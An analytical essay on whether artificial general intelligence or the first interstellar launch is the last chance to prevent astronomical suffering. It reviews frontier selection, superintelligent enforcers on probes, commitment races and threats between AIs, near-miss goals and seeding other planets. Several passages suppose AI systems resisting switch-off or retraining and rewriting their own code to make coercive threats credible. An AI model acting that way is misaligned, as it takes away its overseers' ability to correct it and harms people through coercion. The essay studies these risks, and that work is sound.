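Under a permanent division, a cruel power that received 1 per cent of the stars could not take the other 99 per cent, but nobody could take its share by force either. Its neighbours could still try to buy it out or pay it to stop a practice, which might work if the cruelty was a by-product of something profitable. A ruler who valued the suffering for its own sake would be much harder to persuade, and paying one could encourage others to threaten cruelty to get paid.

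Nobody has agreed on how to divide the stars, and existing law is not much help. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but American law and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles signed by the United States and its partners, let companies keep the material they mine. According to Stone, nothing now forbids a company from mining asteroids and turning them into solar collectors until it has built a Dyson swarm. If the great powers signed an agreement to divide the stars and could enforce it, that agreement might settle who would rule most of the galaxy, years before any ship left.

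## Would colonies run by AI keep the values they left with?

Much of the case for launch as the point of no return depends on settlers' values drifting when nobody at home can change them back. AI settlers' values might not drift at all. If their builders can store a set of values exactly and check each copy against the original, a colony on the far side of the galaxy could still have its founders' values a million years later. Launch would then spread whatever values the builders had installed, good or bad.

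The builders might have, say, a 5 per cent chance of making a terrible mistake, such as overlooking that a certain kind of artificial mind can suffer. If a million colonies each ran that risk independently, about 50,000 would make the mistake, and most of their neighbours would be able to recognise it. If all million ran copies of one system, there would be a 95 per cent chance that none made it and a 5 per cent chance that all did. The expected number of colonies making the mistake is the same in both cases, but if the copies did make it, no colony would be left to object.

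Colonies could still depart from their founders' values. Competition between settlers might favour values that nobody chose, or the AI that governs a colony might fail or lose control of it.

### Selection at the frontier

Hanson (1998) argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that competition would eventually decide how settlers behave at the edge of an expanding civilization, whatever its founders wanted. In his model, a probe called a seed lands at a star, builds industry there and launches more seeds. Whoever reaches a star first keeps it. Colonies act independently, and their values differ at least slightly.

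Let x be the distance a seed flies and T the time between one landing and the next, including the years spent building. A line of colonies then advances at an average speed of x/T. The number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R/(C × A),

where R is the wealth the colony has built up by the time it launches, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. The frontier belongs to the settlers who make x/T as large as they can while keeping G at 1 or more. Hanson shows that they end up with G exactly equal to 1. If two descendants of every colony survived, some colonies could launch a little sooner or fly a little further, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of the rest.

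Spending wealth on anything other than launching seeds can put a colony's descendants far behind. Suppose, for illustration, that good stars are 10 light-years apart, seeds fly at 0.9c, and only one in a thousand survives. A colony starts with enough wealth for one seed and doubles its wealth every year, so it can afford about a thousand seeds after ten years. A colony that spends half its wealth on its inhabitants' welfare before launching needs an eleventh year. If this happens at every hop, its descendants are a thousand years behind after a thousand hops, or 10,000 light-years, and others already own the best stars.

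Hanson expects settlers who fall behind to spend nearly everything on catching up, because their ancestors won by doing so. He compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He acknowledges that he did not model property rights, cooperation between colonies, or slower settlers with different values who might come later.

In a later book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson imagines the result a million years from now. Life at the frontier is as hard as it is for most wild animals today and was for most humans through history, though he thinks the settlers could still find value and happiness in it. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

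The chapter also suggests that the point of no return may come some time after the first launch, because while the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced expeditions can overrun settlers who break the rules. Once growth and invention have slowed, and enough settlers with varied values are far away and moving fast, no threat or reward from home can make them cooperate.

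Hanson allows for an exception. If a stable central government kept all colonists to nearly the same personality for a million years, and each colonist worked to prevent any variation, that personality would decide how colonization went. He treats this as an extreme case, but it is close to what the writers who worry about lock-in think AGI could make possible.

### How much would good values slow a colony down?

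Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, replied to Hanson in 2012 by imagining a race between two groups. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could do everything the Locusts do until they had settled the most distant galaxies within reach, and then turn to making people happy. In the example above, the kinder colony could launch its thousand seeds in the tenth year and look after its inhabitants afterwards.

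Unlike the Locusts, the Eudaimonians would need to carry instructions for what to do after colonizing. Any self-replicating probe needs an enormous store of data about astronomy and engineering, and Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to it. Because the rest of the probe could be far heavier than its memory, they might slow its journey by only a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days, which is a much smaller difference than accidents along the way would make.

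Such a small handicap would be decisive only in an endless race. To gain 10 light-years on the Eudaimonians, the Locusts would have to travel 10 trillion light-years, about 600 times as far as light leaving Earth now can ever get, because the universe is expanding. Hanson agreed that patient settlers could keep up this way, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that patience is easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

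Shulman's argument also applies to cruel founders. Someone who wanted to fill galaxies with suffering could send an equally small set of instructions and wait just as patiently. If Shulman is right, selection at the frontier would neither corrupt good values nor remove bad ones, and what happened behind the frontier would depend on the values the founders had installed. Similarly, in his later chapter, Hanson thinks competition selects only weakly against leaving a few settlers behind at each star, and that these settlers could defend it against invaders indefinitely. What a region was like long after the frontier had passed would therefore depend on what those settlers wanted.

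### What if burning everything buys speed?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, examined how arguments like Shulman's could fail. They rely on what Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, called the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. Carlsmith says Locusts may break this assumption, because they might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Settlers who wanted to use the galaxy could not copy this strategy without destroying the galaxy.

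He distinguishes this from an ordinary race, in which everyone wastes resources but would rather not. Those racers can agree to slow down, and better technology may help them keep the agreement. Locusts have no reason to agree, because they want to burn resources to expand.

The danger depends on how much extra speed a colony can buy. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated this for a civilization that can turn matter entirely into energy. If it makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them, they reach a speed of

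v = c√(1 − f²).

Probes travel at 0.87c if they make up half the mass, 0.995c if they make up a tenth, and 0.99995c if they make up a hundredth. Cutting that share from a tenth to a hundredth would get a probe to a galaxy a billion light-years away about five million years sooner, which matters a great deal if whoever arrives first keeps the galaxy.

But gas and dust in space limit a probe's speed before a colony has to burn everything. The thin gas strikes a fast probe like a beam of radiation. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, and a metre-long needle at about 0.9999c. Heavier shielding helps against dust. Once every group can reach the speed limit, burning more fuel gives nobody an advantage.

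Reaching high speeds also takes only a tiny share of the resources to be gained. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes at 0.96c towards every star in the reachable universe. He concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste much. He allows that launching vast numbers of probes makes sense in two cases, when the route is so dangerous that few would survive it, and when rivals are racing at the speed limit and each probe has a small chance of arriving first.

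Sandberg's scheme also leaves less time for selection. Hanson's settlers cross space in many short hops, and every hop gives faster or greedier colonies a chance to pull ahead. Crossing the Milky Way in 10-light-year hops would take about 10,000 generations. If each generation had a one-in-100,000 chance of a lasting change in values, about 10 per cent of the colonies at the far side would have changed, whereas a probe that flew there directly would face the risk only once.

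Sandberg finds that if two groups leave from the same place with the same technology, the one with more resources can send faster probes and reach every target first, unless the other group surprises it. So the balance of power at home might decide whose values spread. He also warns that if people set bad ground rules, or none, before distant colonies lose contact, the colonies could waste resources on a huge scale.

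### When cruelty is an advantage

Patience doesn't help settlers with good values if the most competitive way to run a colony causes suffering. Carlsmith lists this among the ways that good values might lose, along with a refusal to lie or steal, the need to protect frail human bodies, and the time it takes to reflect. A rival might not notice the suffering it causes. Settlers with good values could copy its methods only by causing the same suffering, and behaving well later couldn't make up for it.

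Assadi describes a case of this kind, in which digital minds that competed for work might evolve to do their jobs better, either by taking more joy in the work or by being more afraid of doing it badly. If fear turned out to work better, an economy of such minds could contain a great deal of suffering that nobody had wanted. In an extreme case, which he takes from Bostrom, the minds might lose consciousness altogether because it was of no use in competition, leaving a future with no experience in it and therefore no suffering.

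Competition can also change the values of the people who would have to stop it. Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition produces a world that almost nobody would have chosen. He argues that even if the survivors later gained the power to choose, competition would already have changed what they wanted.

He offers a way to estimate the minimum probability of an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable without a world government, strong cooperation between states or a strong advantage for defenders, it is at least as likely as the absence of all three. For example, if there is a 50 per cent chance of no world government, a 50 per cent chance that cooperation then fails too, and a 50 per cent chance that defenders then lack a strong advantage, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 per cent.

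Carlsmith doubts that a world of Locusts would be entirely bleak, because building spaceships takes intelligence, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself. He compares such a world to nature, which many people find a mixture of good and bad. But he thinks nobody should risk unlimited competition, because it could plausibly be terrible. A reader of the talk was less worried, and guessed that defenders have about an 80 per cent chance of having the advantage in space. On that view, letting Locusts compete freely would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent.

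Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need considerable limits on competition, perhaps including a ban on creating Locusts. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Such limits might also fail, because selection happens at many levels inside any society, and preventing all of it would take extraordinary foresight and control.

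### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a way to impose such limits across light-years. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people, property and contracts. The AI Futures Project had mentioned the idea in a supplement on space governance, and Aviel Parrack had suggested something similar in his comment on Stone's 2025 post.

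The reasoning starts from delay. In a footnote, Forethought cites an observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months. Light takes 17 times as long to reach the nearest star. So the enforcer has to live in the colony, and has to prevent the worst acts because nobody can punish them in time. The plan works as follows:

1. Every probe that leaves the Solar System carries a superintelligent enforcer. Very slow craft, and craft that can't replicate themselves, could safely go without one.
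2. The enforcer keeps decisive power in its colony. It watches the growth of industry, and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its goals or can't interfere with it.
3. It lets no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself, and none that breaks whatever rules people have agreed against wasteful racing.
4. It enforces a short code: respect other people's property, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical suffering. To do this, it or a delegate audits how the colony uses its computers and other resources.
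5. It accepts changes to the code from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote by everyone, and warnings about newly discovered dangers.

As long as they follow the code, the inhabitants govern themselves however they like. The third rule would deal with Hanson's frontier, since a Locust colony could launch only as fast as the rules allowed, and each of its daughter colonies would have an enforcer too. The fourth rule would stop a colony from gaining an advantage through suffering, if the scale of the suffering was large enough to count.

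An enforcer could also make promises between distant colonies binding. Forethought imagines someone on Earth who honours a bargain with someone in the Andromeda galaxy for two million years before hearing that the other side has cheated. With enforcers at both ends, people who cared about suffering could compensate a distant colony for giving up a cruel practice the code allowed, and trust that it had stopped.

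In a footnote, Forethought defines 100 per cent reliability as an expected number of failures well below one across all civilizations and the whole future. Suppose people settle 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, with one enforcer per star system. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.01, each enforcer would need a lifetime chance of failure of about 5 in 10^24. Preventing disasters that spread requires this standard, because a single failure could destroy everyone. A ban on suffering could prevent most of the harm with much less reliable enforcement. Enforcers that failed one time in a million would still protect 99.9999 per cent of star systems, though 2 × 10^15 systems would be unguarded.

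### What could go wrong with the enforcers?

Forethought calls its own proposal a lock-in event. The code could end moral progress if it is too broad and too hard to change, but people will find ways round it or rewrite it if it is too narrow or too easy to change. As the universe expands, updates from the centre will eventually stop reaching distant settlements, so the version of the code they hold by then will be final.

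A ban on astronomical suffering also has to specify which minds can suffer. Suppose the code leaves out a kind of artificial mind that does suffer. If a colony mistreats such minds, its enforcer will do nothing. Enforcers elsewhere might even stop a rescue, because a fleet sent to free the victims would be seizing another colony's property, which the code forbids. An incomplete code could therefore protect the colony from intervention more reliably than distance alone would.

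A shared flaw is another danger. If all the enforcers are identical, any bug affects every colony, and no colony can overthrow its enforcer. Forethought suggests building several different designs that enforce the same code, but admits that each extra design adds to the chance that at least one is faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and each colony has a single enforcer.

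| Arrangement | Chance that at least one design is flawed | Chance that every colony has a flawed enforcer | Expected share of colonies with a flawed enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, each in a tenth of colonies | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 | 1% |

The code's two purposes call for different engineering. For dangers that spread, giving every colony the same enforcer design is safer, because a single flawed enforcer may be enough to let a disaster through. For suffering, the expected share of unprotected colonies is the same with one design or ten, but with ten it is almost impossible for the enforcers to fail in every colony.

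Enforcers would also have to watch people closely. Forethought thinks they might need to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system, and accepts that this would make the future worse for people who value privacy or self-government. Preventing suffering might require even more intrusion, since computers running suffering minds could look like any others from the outside. Forethought would not trust any existing government with such power, and would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the enforcers would stick to the narrow code.

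To limit this intrusion, Forethought suggests that enforcers could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the rest. On some theories of the far future, most people will live after that time, so only a small fraction would ever be under surveillance. Forethought concedes that this would not prevent suffering risks. If the enforcers switched off after 150 billion years, when no galaxy outside our own group will be reachable from here, and the colonies lasted a trillion years, the colonies would be unguarded for 85 per cent of their history. A code meant to prevent suffering would need enforcers that never switched off, and people would have to accept permanent surveillance.

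### Stone's other plans

In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone (2026) puts the chance that the galaxy-wide disasters described in his 2025 post are possible at between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on the day. He argues that such a disaster becomes nearly certain when actors in space are powerful, divergent and abundant. Removing any one of these features would reduce the danger.

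To limit power, people could cap how many star systems anyone may own and give an enforcer enough resources to stop anyone who exceeded the cap. But the enforcer might become corrupt, or its values might drift. Neighbours could police the cap instead, but a few colonies that thought the rule stupid could then pool their resources to break it. Stone also quotes Jacob Watts's suggestion that a machine system built into every colony's infrastructure could watch for forbidden projects and raise the alarm, with little power of its own.

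To limit divergence, people could make every colony behave in the same predictable way and send updates on moral theories and new dangers from one centre. Stone recognizes that this centre would be a dangerous single point of failure. Divergence might also disappear on its own if advanced civilizations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, which he considers one of the strongest reasons to worry less. This possibility is less reassuring about suffering than about the destruction of the universe, because every civilization has a selfish reason to avoid that destruction, while a colony may lose nothing by ignoring the pain of minds it has power over.

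To limit the number of independent societies, people could stay at home, though Stone rejects this as a waste of the universe's resources. They could also send only machines that harvest energy or run happy minds, or use the sealed virtual worlds that Ord suggested. All these options assume that no aliens exist, because people can't limit how many there are.

Stone designed these plans to prevent destruction, though he also asks that any solution not make s-risks more likely. The plans could still allow suffering, each in a different way.

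| Plan | Where suffering could still arise |
|---|---|
| Cap what anyone may own | In any colony under the cap, or under the enforcer if it turned cruel |
| Run every colony the same way | Everywhere at once, if the shared values were wrong or someone captured the centre |
| Send machines and no independent societies | In the machines, if they can suffer |
| Confine people to virtual worlds | Inside those worlds |

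The cap shows how much the two aims can differ. A single star might be too weak to trigger a galaxy-destroying disaster. But if an artificial mind used as much power as a human brain, about 20 watts, the Sun's output could run 2 × 10^25 such minds, more than a quadrillion times the present human population. Forethought's code covers this case because it forbids astronomical suffering directly.

Stone doesn't pick a favourite, because he doesn't want to help lock in any particular goal. He expects a superintelligence to replace any plan made now, and thinks work on aligning AI is more useful at present.

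### When would the decisive moment come?

If enforcers like Forethought's work, central correction becomes less important. A colony would carry its own means of detecting and stopping an atrocity, and its distance from Earth would matter only for updates. The remaining decisions would be what the code contains, how it can be changed and how the enforcer is designed. People would have to make most of them after AGI, because the enforcer has to be superintelligent, but before launching the first probe that could win a race for space. Forethought warns against sending enforcers later, because colonies without one might outrun or overpower them.

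This moves the decisive moment closer to AGI than to launch in one respect. The rule that every probe must carry an enforcer works only if somebody can stop a launch that breaks it. A group that secretly launched a self-replicating probe without an enforcer could found colonies that no enforcer controlled. So before the code can bind distant colonies, a single power or a reliable agreement has to control every launch site in the Solar System. Whoever has that control will also have the most say in what the code forbids, so if they are indifferent to artificial minds, the colonies will be too.

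If people can build reliable AI but not trustworthy enforcers, launch is still irreversible. Exact copying would then prevent drift, but it would also preserve every mistake the builders made, in colonies that might be impossible to conquer. If people can't make AI keep its values either, the original launch argument still holds, including its claims about divergence and selection. The reprisals Hanson describes would give people at home some extra time, but only while they stayed richer and more advanced than the settlers.

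The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt concludes in *The Case Against the Stars* (2026) that people should not start any effectively irreversible colonization until they have demonstrated strong safeguards against suffering. He applies this to probes that seed other worlds with microbes, independent colonies that could expand further, and self-replicating probes.

A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested a way to gather such evidence. People could increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what goes wrong, and repeat, instead of handing out galaxies at once. The reader counted about seven more steps before each person had a full share of a Dyson swarm around the Sun. At every step, a faulty enforcer or a cruel settlement would be within hours of help. The trials could reveal bugs, loopholes and kinds of suffering that the code didn't cover. They would provide less evidence about failures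 that take a million years to appear, or about what an enforcer does when it knows that nobody can reach it.

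## Which suffering risks are decided at AGI and which at launch?

Unless a reliable enforcer travels with every probe, the last chance to correct a suffering risk depends on the kind of risk. People may determine some of these risks while they are still building AGI, long before any harm appears, and could set another in motion before AGI exists.

### Threats between AI systems

Powerful AI systems might cause suffering on purpose to force concessions from one another. If one AI cared about people, its opponent could threaten to create and torment millions of digital people. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, warns that threats may be especially harmful when they involve powerful agents that represent human values.

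In Clifton's model, a target that gives in to a threat loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2, since causing harm takes effort and may bring retaliation. Such a threat is normally not credible, because once the target has refused, the threatener would lose 2 and gain nothing by carrying it out. But an AI might be able to rewrite its own code to force itself to carry out the threat. The target would then lose less by giving in, and the threat would be worth making if the chance of the target giving in was above two in seven.

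The target of a threat can protect itself by removing its own ability to give in, as long as the threatener finds out in time. So each side gains by committing first. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AIs that care only about consequences would hurry to commit, since whoever learns of the other's commitment has to adapt to it. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, the threatener must carry out the threat and the target can't give in to prevent it.

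Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish bullies heavily. Their ideas of bullying differ slightly, so when they meet many years later they are locked into all-out war. The difference could be technical. Suppose two AIs have to divide 100 star systems and get nothing if they can't agree. A values every system equally, while B has no use for more than 50 of them. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A has bound itself to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, together they demand about 117 systems, and each sees the other as the bully.

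The two AIs might not meet until both had settled many stars, but they made the mistake when they fixed their rules. If they fixed them thoroughly, nobody who noticed the clash before the first launch could change them. Kokotajlo expects the pressure to commit early to push AIs into deciding while they still know too little, so the deadline for preventing the clash falls soon after AGI.

He anticipates the objection that an AGI would be too clever to do this, and replies that each AI would want to think longer but would fear that the other might commit in the meantime. Others point out that people seldom carry out terrible threats, and he answers that people can't bind themselves just by editing their own code. He holds these claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is big. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, argued that a superintelligence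 could escape the race. Within days its writer reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the method would stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) is more hopeful. It predicts that advanced AIs will probably find ways of bargaining that make conflict less harmful, but warns that people or early AIs could rule these out by mistake. In one such method, called a surrogate goal, the AI adopts an extra goal that matters to nobody, such as keeping a certain pattern off a screen, and gives in to threats against it as readily as to threats against people. If the harmless threat is slightly easier to carry out, an opponent will prefer it, and nobody suffers if the bargaining fails.

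The Center thinks surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Developers could also block them accidentally. For example, they might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval as a precaution, and then a war between AIs might kill everyone who could approve the change.

Launch can still make this risk worse. In one of the Center's examples, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. If they are 10 light-years apart, verification takes at least 10 years.

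Launch also adds parties who might clash. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. With Clifton's payoffs, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, while both lose 10 if they crash. If neither can tell what the other will do, the balanced strategy is for each to drive straight one time in ten, so they crash in 1 per cent of games. Two powers on Earth make one pair, but a thousand independent colonies make 499,500, and about 5,000 of those would crash at the same rate. That estimate is high, since many distant colonies would have nothing to fight over. Clifton expects less conflict once a single actor dominates, though research on international relations suggests that the safest distribution of power is harder to identify.

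### Digital minds at work

Artificial minds could also suffer because their work is useful and nobody checks how it feels to them. Baumann models this risk on factory farming. Gottlieb draws an optimistic lesson from the same example, because people would presumably switch to lab-grown meat if it were as good and as cheap. Gottlieb adds that space settlers would have a particular reason to develop it, because raising livestock in a colony is impractical.

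The digital equivalent of a meat substitute would be a system that does the same work and feels nothing. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a computer program is in pain, so companies might never learn that they needed such a system. If they did, they would have to find one while the economy was coming to rely on the existing design. Banning suffering minds would cost at most roughly 2 per cent of output when they do 2 per cent of all work, but once they do 90 per cent, a ban without a substitute would ruin almost everyone, including its supporters.

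The norms that matter would thus form in the years after AGI, when legislatures first decide whether artificial minds have any protection and companies choose which designs to copy. Reform at home has no physical deadline. It gets harder as dependence grows, but it stays possible until an institution that refuses to change takes control. For colonies, the last sure chance is launch, because a probe that accepts no updates will build whatever minds its makers installed. Checking afterwards would be difficult because, as Forethought notes, computers plausibly look much the same from space whatever minds they run.

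### Goals that are almost right

An AI with the wrong goals won't necessarily cause much suffering. If it wants only to make paperclips, it has no reason to create minds except as workers. An AI whose goals are nearly right might want to fill the galaxy with people, and a small error about what is good for them could make them all miserable. If its builders trained it to make people happy, and it learned to recognise happiness by what people say, it might create trillions of minds that suffer but can't say so.

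Clifton asks whether misaligned AI is more likely to be a "near-miss" of this kind or to have goals far from human ones, but leaves the question open. Effective Thesis' *Preventing S-risks* includes Tomasik's essay on suffering from slightly misaligned AI in its reading list. Kokotajlo also warns that if an AGI with good values fought other powerful agents, people might wish they had built the paperclip maker.

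Partial progress in aligning AI could therefore raise this risk before lowering it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI's goals have a 60 per cent chance of being far off, a 1 per cent chance of being a near miss and a 39 per cent chance of being right. Better methods might change these chances to 40, 5 and 55 per cent. Success would be more likely, but a near miss, the worst outcome, would be five times as likely.

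People lose the chance to correct an AI when they can no longer switch it off or retrain it. That could happen soon after AGI or some years later, but a launch is unlikely to come first, because an AI powerful enough to run industry in space could probably already resist its makers. As long as the AI accepts corrections, people can repair its errors, even in distant copies that accept updates.

Within years of AGI, AI soldiers and officials could make a cruel ruler impossible to remove. Launch would then only extend the ruler's reach.

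### Seeding other planets with microbes

Directed panspermia, which means sending microbes to a lifeless planet so that life can evolve there, does not require AGI. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, describes a possible mission in which lasers push a light probe to high speed, a magnetic or electric sail slows it down near the target star, and the probe releases its microbes on the planet. Because no crew has to survive the trip, this could be cheap and could become possible before large-scale space settlement. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, expects that even small nations or rich individuals will be able to afford it very soon.

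Microbes presumably feel nothing, but their descendants might. In *To seed or not to seed*, Sandberg and Soryl (2025) warn of astronomical suffering if sentient life evolves. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an undated draft, summarizes O'Brien's argument that evolution favours scarcity and antagonism wherever it happens, and that suffering tends to come with both. The draft adds that pain is useful because it steers animals away from injury and predators, and cites evidence that punishment guides behaviour better than reward.

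Sivula uses trout, which lay between 200 and 6,000 eggs in a season, to show how many animals die young. If the population stays level, only about two of a pair's offspring, on average, survive to replace their parents. Many of the rest die before they can feel anything. Biologists and philosophers still dispute whether suffering outweighs pleasure in nature, and Sivula thinks current research can't settle the question.

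One seeded planet might not count as a suffering risk. Animals have existed on Earth for about 600 million years, so a planet like ours would need that many years of animal life to match the suffering here so far. Exceeding it a thousandfold would take a thousand such planets, or one planet that kept its animals for 600 billion years. Sivula notes that some red dwarf stars shine for trillions of years.

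The draft says seeding could hardly be undone, particularly since its planners would choose the hardiest organisms they could. It calls the choice lopsided because people who wait can still seed planets later, but may be unable to reverse the seeding once it is done. The draft is right that life would be hard to remove once established, but launch is a less strict deadline for preventing suffering than this suggests. Evolution is so slow that a surviving civilization would have plenty of time to reach the planet and sterilize it before animals appeared, even if it failed to overtake the probe.

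Planners could also send probes that look for signs of life on arrival and abort if they find any, as Sivula suggests. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* mentions a "kill switch" that could destroy the introduced life if the planet turned out to have its own. A switch built into the organisms would probably not last long, though, since any mutant that lost it would outlive the others.

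But someone has to be there to intervene. Supporters of panspermia want it partly as insurance against human extinction, and Sivula quotes Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity won't survive the next century. If humanity did die out, seeding would do the most for its supporters' aim, but life on the seeded planets would carry on with nobody able to correct it.

Even survivors might leave the seeded life alone, because many would think that life has value in itself, and once animals had evolved, removing them would mean killing them. The draft defends the distinction between preventing such life and ending it, noting that someone can think people shouldn't conceive children they intend to abandon without being committed to killing orphans. A mission could also shorten the time available before animals evolve by carrying more advanced organisms. Sivula considers sending plant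 seeds and giving evolution a head start.

Sivula and Sandberg both advise waiting, although Sandberg thinks we can't wait too long. People could also bring wild animals to other planets by terraforming them (making them habitable), or create wild animals in virtual worlds. Tomasik warns about the suffering in such ecosystems. These projects need settlers or powerful computers, so people's values after AGI would probably affect them more than they would affect a cheap microbe probe sent this century.

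### A single cruel colony

A colony launched with good intentions could also become cruel later, and defence dominance might then keep everyone else from stopping it.

One colony would be enough for a suffering risk by the fixed standard. A full swarm of collectors around a star like the Sun would capture about 2.2 billion times as much light as reaches Earth. If a colony used all that light to run wild habitats as crowded as Earth's, its animals would suffer as much in about 100 days as all animals have in Earth's history.

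A home government's best chance to prevent this is before the ship leaves, since messages take far longer to reach even the nearest star than they took to cross any lasting empire. It could still force a young colony to change before the colony built up its defences, but Stone estimates that building them would take only a couple of decades. Any ships sent to intervene would therefore have to leave before anyone knew they were needed.

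AGI doesn't settle whether a colony will later turn cruel unless it also prevents colonies from changing. A society could treat artificial minds well and stay open to moral argument, yet one of its million colonies could still turn cruel ten thousand years later.

### The deadlines side by side

The table assumes that no enforcer travels with the probes. "Launch" means the departure of the probe or ship in question, which isn't always the first to leave.

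| Kind of suffering risk | Last good chance to correct it | What people could still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and conflict between AI systems | When the AIs make binding commitments, probably soon after AGI | Renegotiate, if the commitments allow it; stop new AIs from making similar ones |
| Mass use of digital minds that suffer | At home, before an institution that refuses change takes control; in colonies, launch | Reform at home; send updates to colonies that accept them |
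| AI with goals that are almost right | When nobody can switch it off or retrain it, probably between AGI and the first launch | Very little, unless other powerful AIs can bargain with it |
| A cruel ruler with permanent power | When loyal AI makes the ruler secure | Wait for a change of heart, or for a rival from outside |
| Wild life seeded on other planets | Launch, if humanity dies out soon; otherwise before animals evolve there | Overtake the probe, or visit and sterilize the planet |
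| A single cruel colony | Launch of that colony, or a few decades after it settles if ships are already on the way | Persuade it or buy it out; help from neighbours or revolt by the victims |

### Does AGI fix the pattern and launch fix the scale?

These deadlines suggest a simple account of the dispute. AGI would fix the pattern, meaning which minds exist and how others treat them, and launch would fix the scale, meaning how many star systems repeat it. The total suffering per year is

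S = N × f × s,

where N is the number of settled systems, f is the share of them with some terrible practice, and s is the suffering the practice causes in one system per year. On this account, people settle f at AGI and N at launch.

This works fairly well for digital minds and for AI with nearly right goals. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the economy after AGI comes to depend on a design of mind that suffers, and that every colony copies the home economy. If civilization stays in the Solar System, the expected number of star systems using that design is 0.1. If it settles a million others, the number is about 100,000. Launch multiplies the expected suffering by about a million but leaves the 10 per cent chance unchanged. Gottlieb, following Ord, similarly argues that a misaligned AGI that struck Earth would probably reach every off-Earth colony, while many other disasters would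 affect only one settlement.

Even in this case, the timing of the launch helps to fix the pattern, because it determines which version of the home society the colonies copy. Suppose that people at home have an even chance of discovering and correcting the mistake within 200 years. If they launch after that, the chance that the colonies make the same mistake falls to 5 per cent. If they launch at once, with probes that accept no updates, it stays at 10 per cent.

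The account doesn't fit seeded planets, because evolution sets the pattern there and a launch could begin it decades before anyone builds AGI. AGI might even help by giving people ships fast enough to catch the probes. The account also fails for a lone cruel colony, because the pattern begins after launch, in a place that never had it before. Each new colony is another chance for the practice to begin, so launch affects f as well as N.

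The risk of conflict between AIs is decided partly at AGI and partly at launch. Early commitments fix how the AIs will behave when they meet, but launch can add rivals that did not exist when the AIs made those commitments.

Whether scale alone can make a catastrophe depends on the definition. Gottlieb points out that space settlement will increase suffering simply because there will be more beings who can suffer, but argues that this shouldn't count as a catastrophe unless lives are vastly worse on the whole than they would otherwise have been. On this view, scale affects how big a catastrophe is but not whether there is one. If the standard is instead fixed at all the suffering in Earth's history, enough planets with an ordinary mixture of joy and pain would together exceed it, so launch could produce a suffering risk without anyone behaving worse than people do now.

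### How much suffering depends on leaving the Solar System?

Nearly all expected future suffering depends on space colonization. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers colonization, by humans or misaligned AI, a major way that cosmic amounts of suffering could come about. Its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* observes that technology has hugely increased suffering on Earth, even though it has plausibly improved the average human life.

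The galaxies within reach contain roughly 2 × 10^21 stars, assuming 100 billion in each. If suffering grows in proportion to the number of stars a civilization uses, even a one-in-a-billion chance of settling all of them makes the expected suffering around other stars about two trillion times that around the Sun. Suffering might not grow in proportion, since distant systems might hold mostly machines that feel nothing. But those systems would have to hold less than a trillionth as much suffering per star as the solar system for most of the expected suffering to be around the Sun.

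People who want to prevent suffering shouldn't necessarily concentrate on launch, because in the formula above, halving f reduces the total exactly as much as halving N. Halving N also halves whatever good the settlers would have done, while halving f need not. How much that matters depends on how you weigh suffering against happiness. Gottlieb borrows a thought experiment from Althaus that asks how many happy inhabitants a utopia would need to be worth creating if it also contained 100 people in extreme suffering. Someone who answers a few hundred has little reason to limit settlement if most lives will be good, but someone who answers a trillion might want to limit it.

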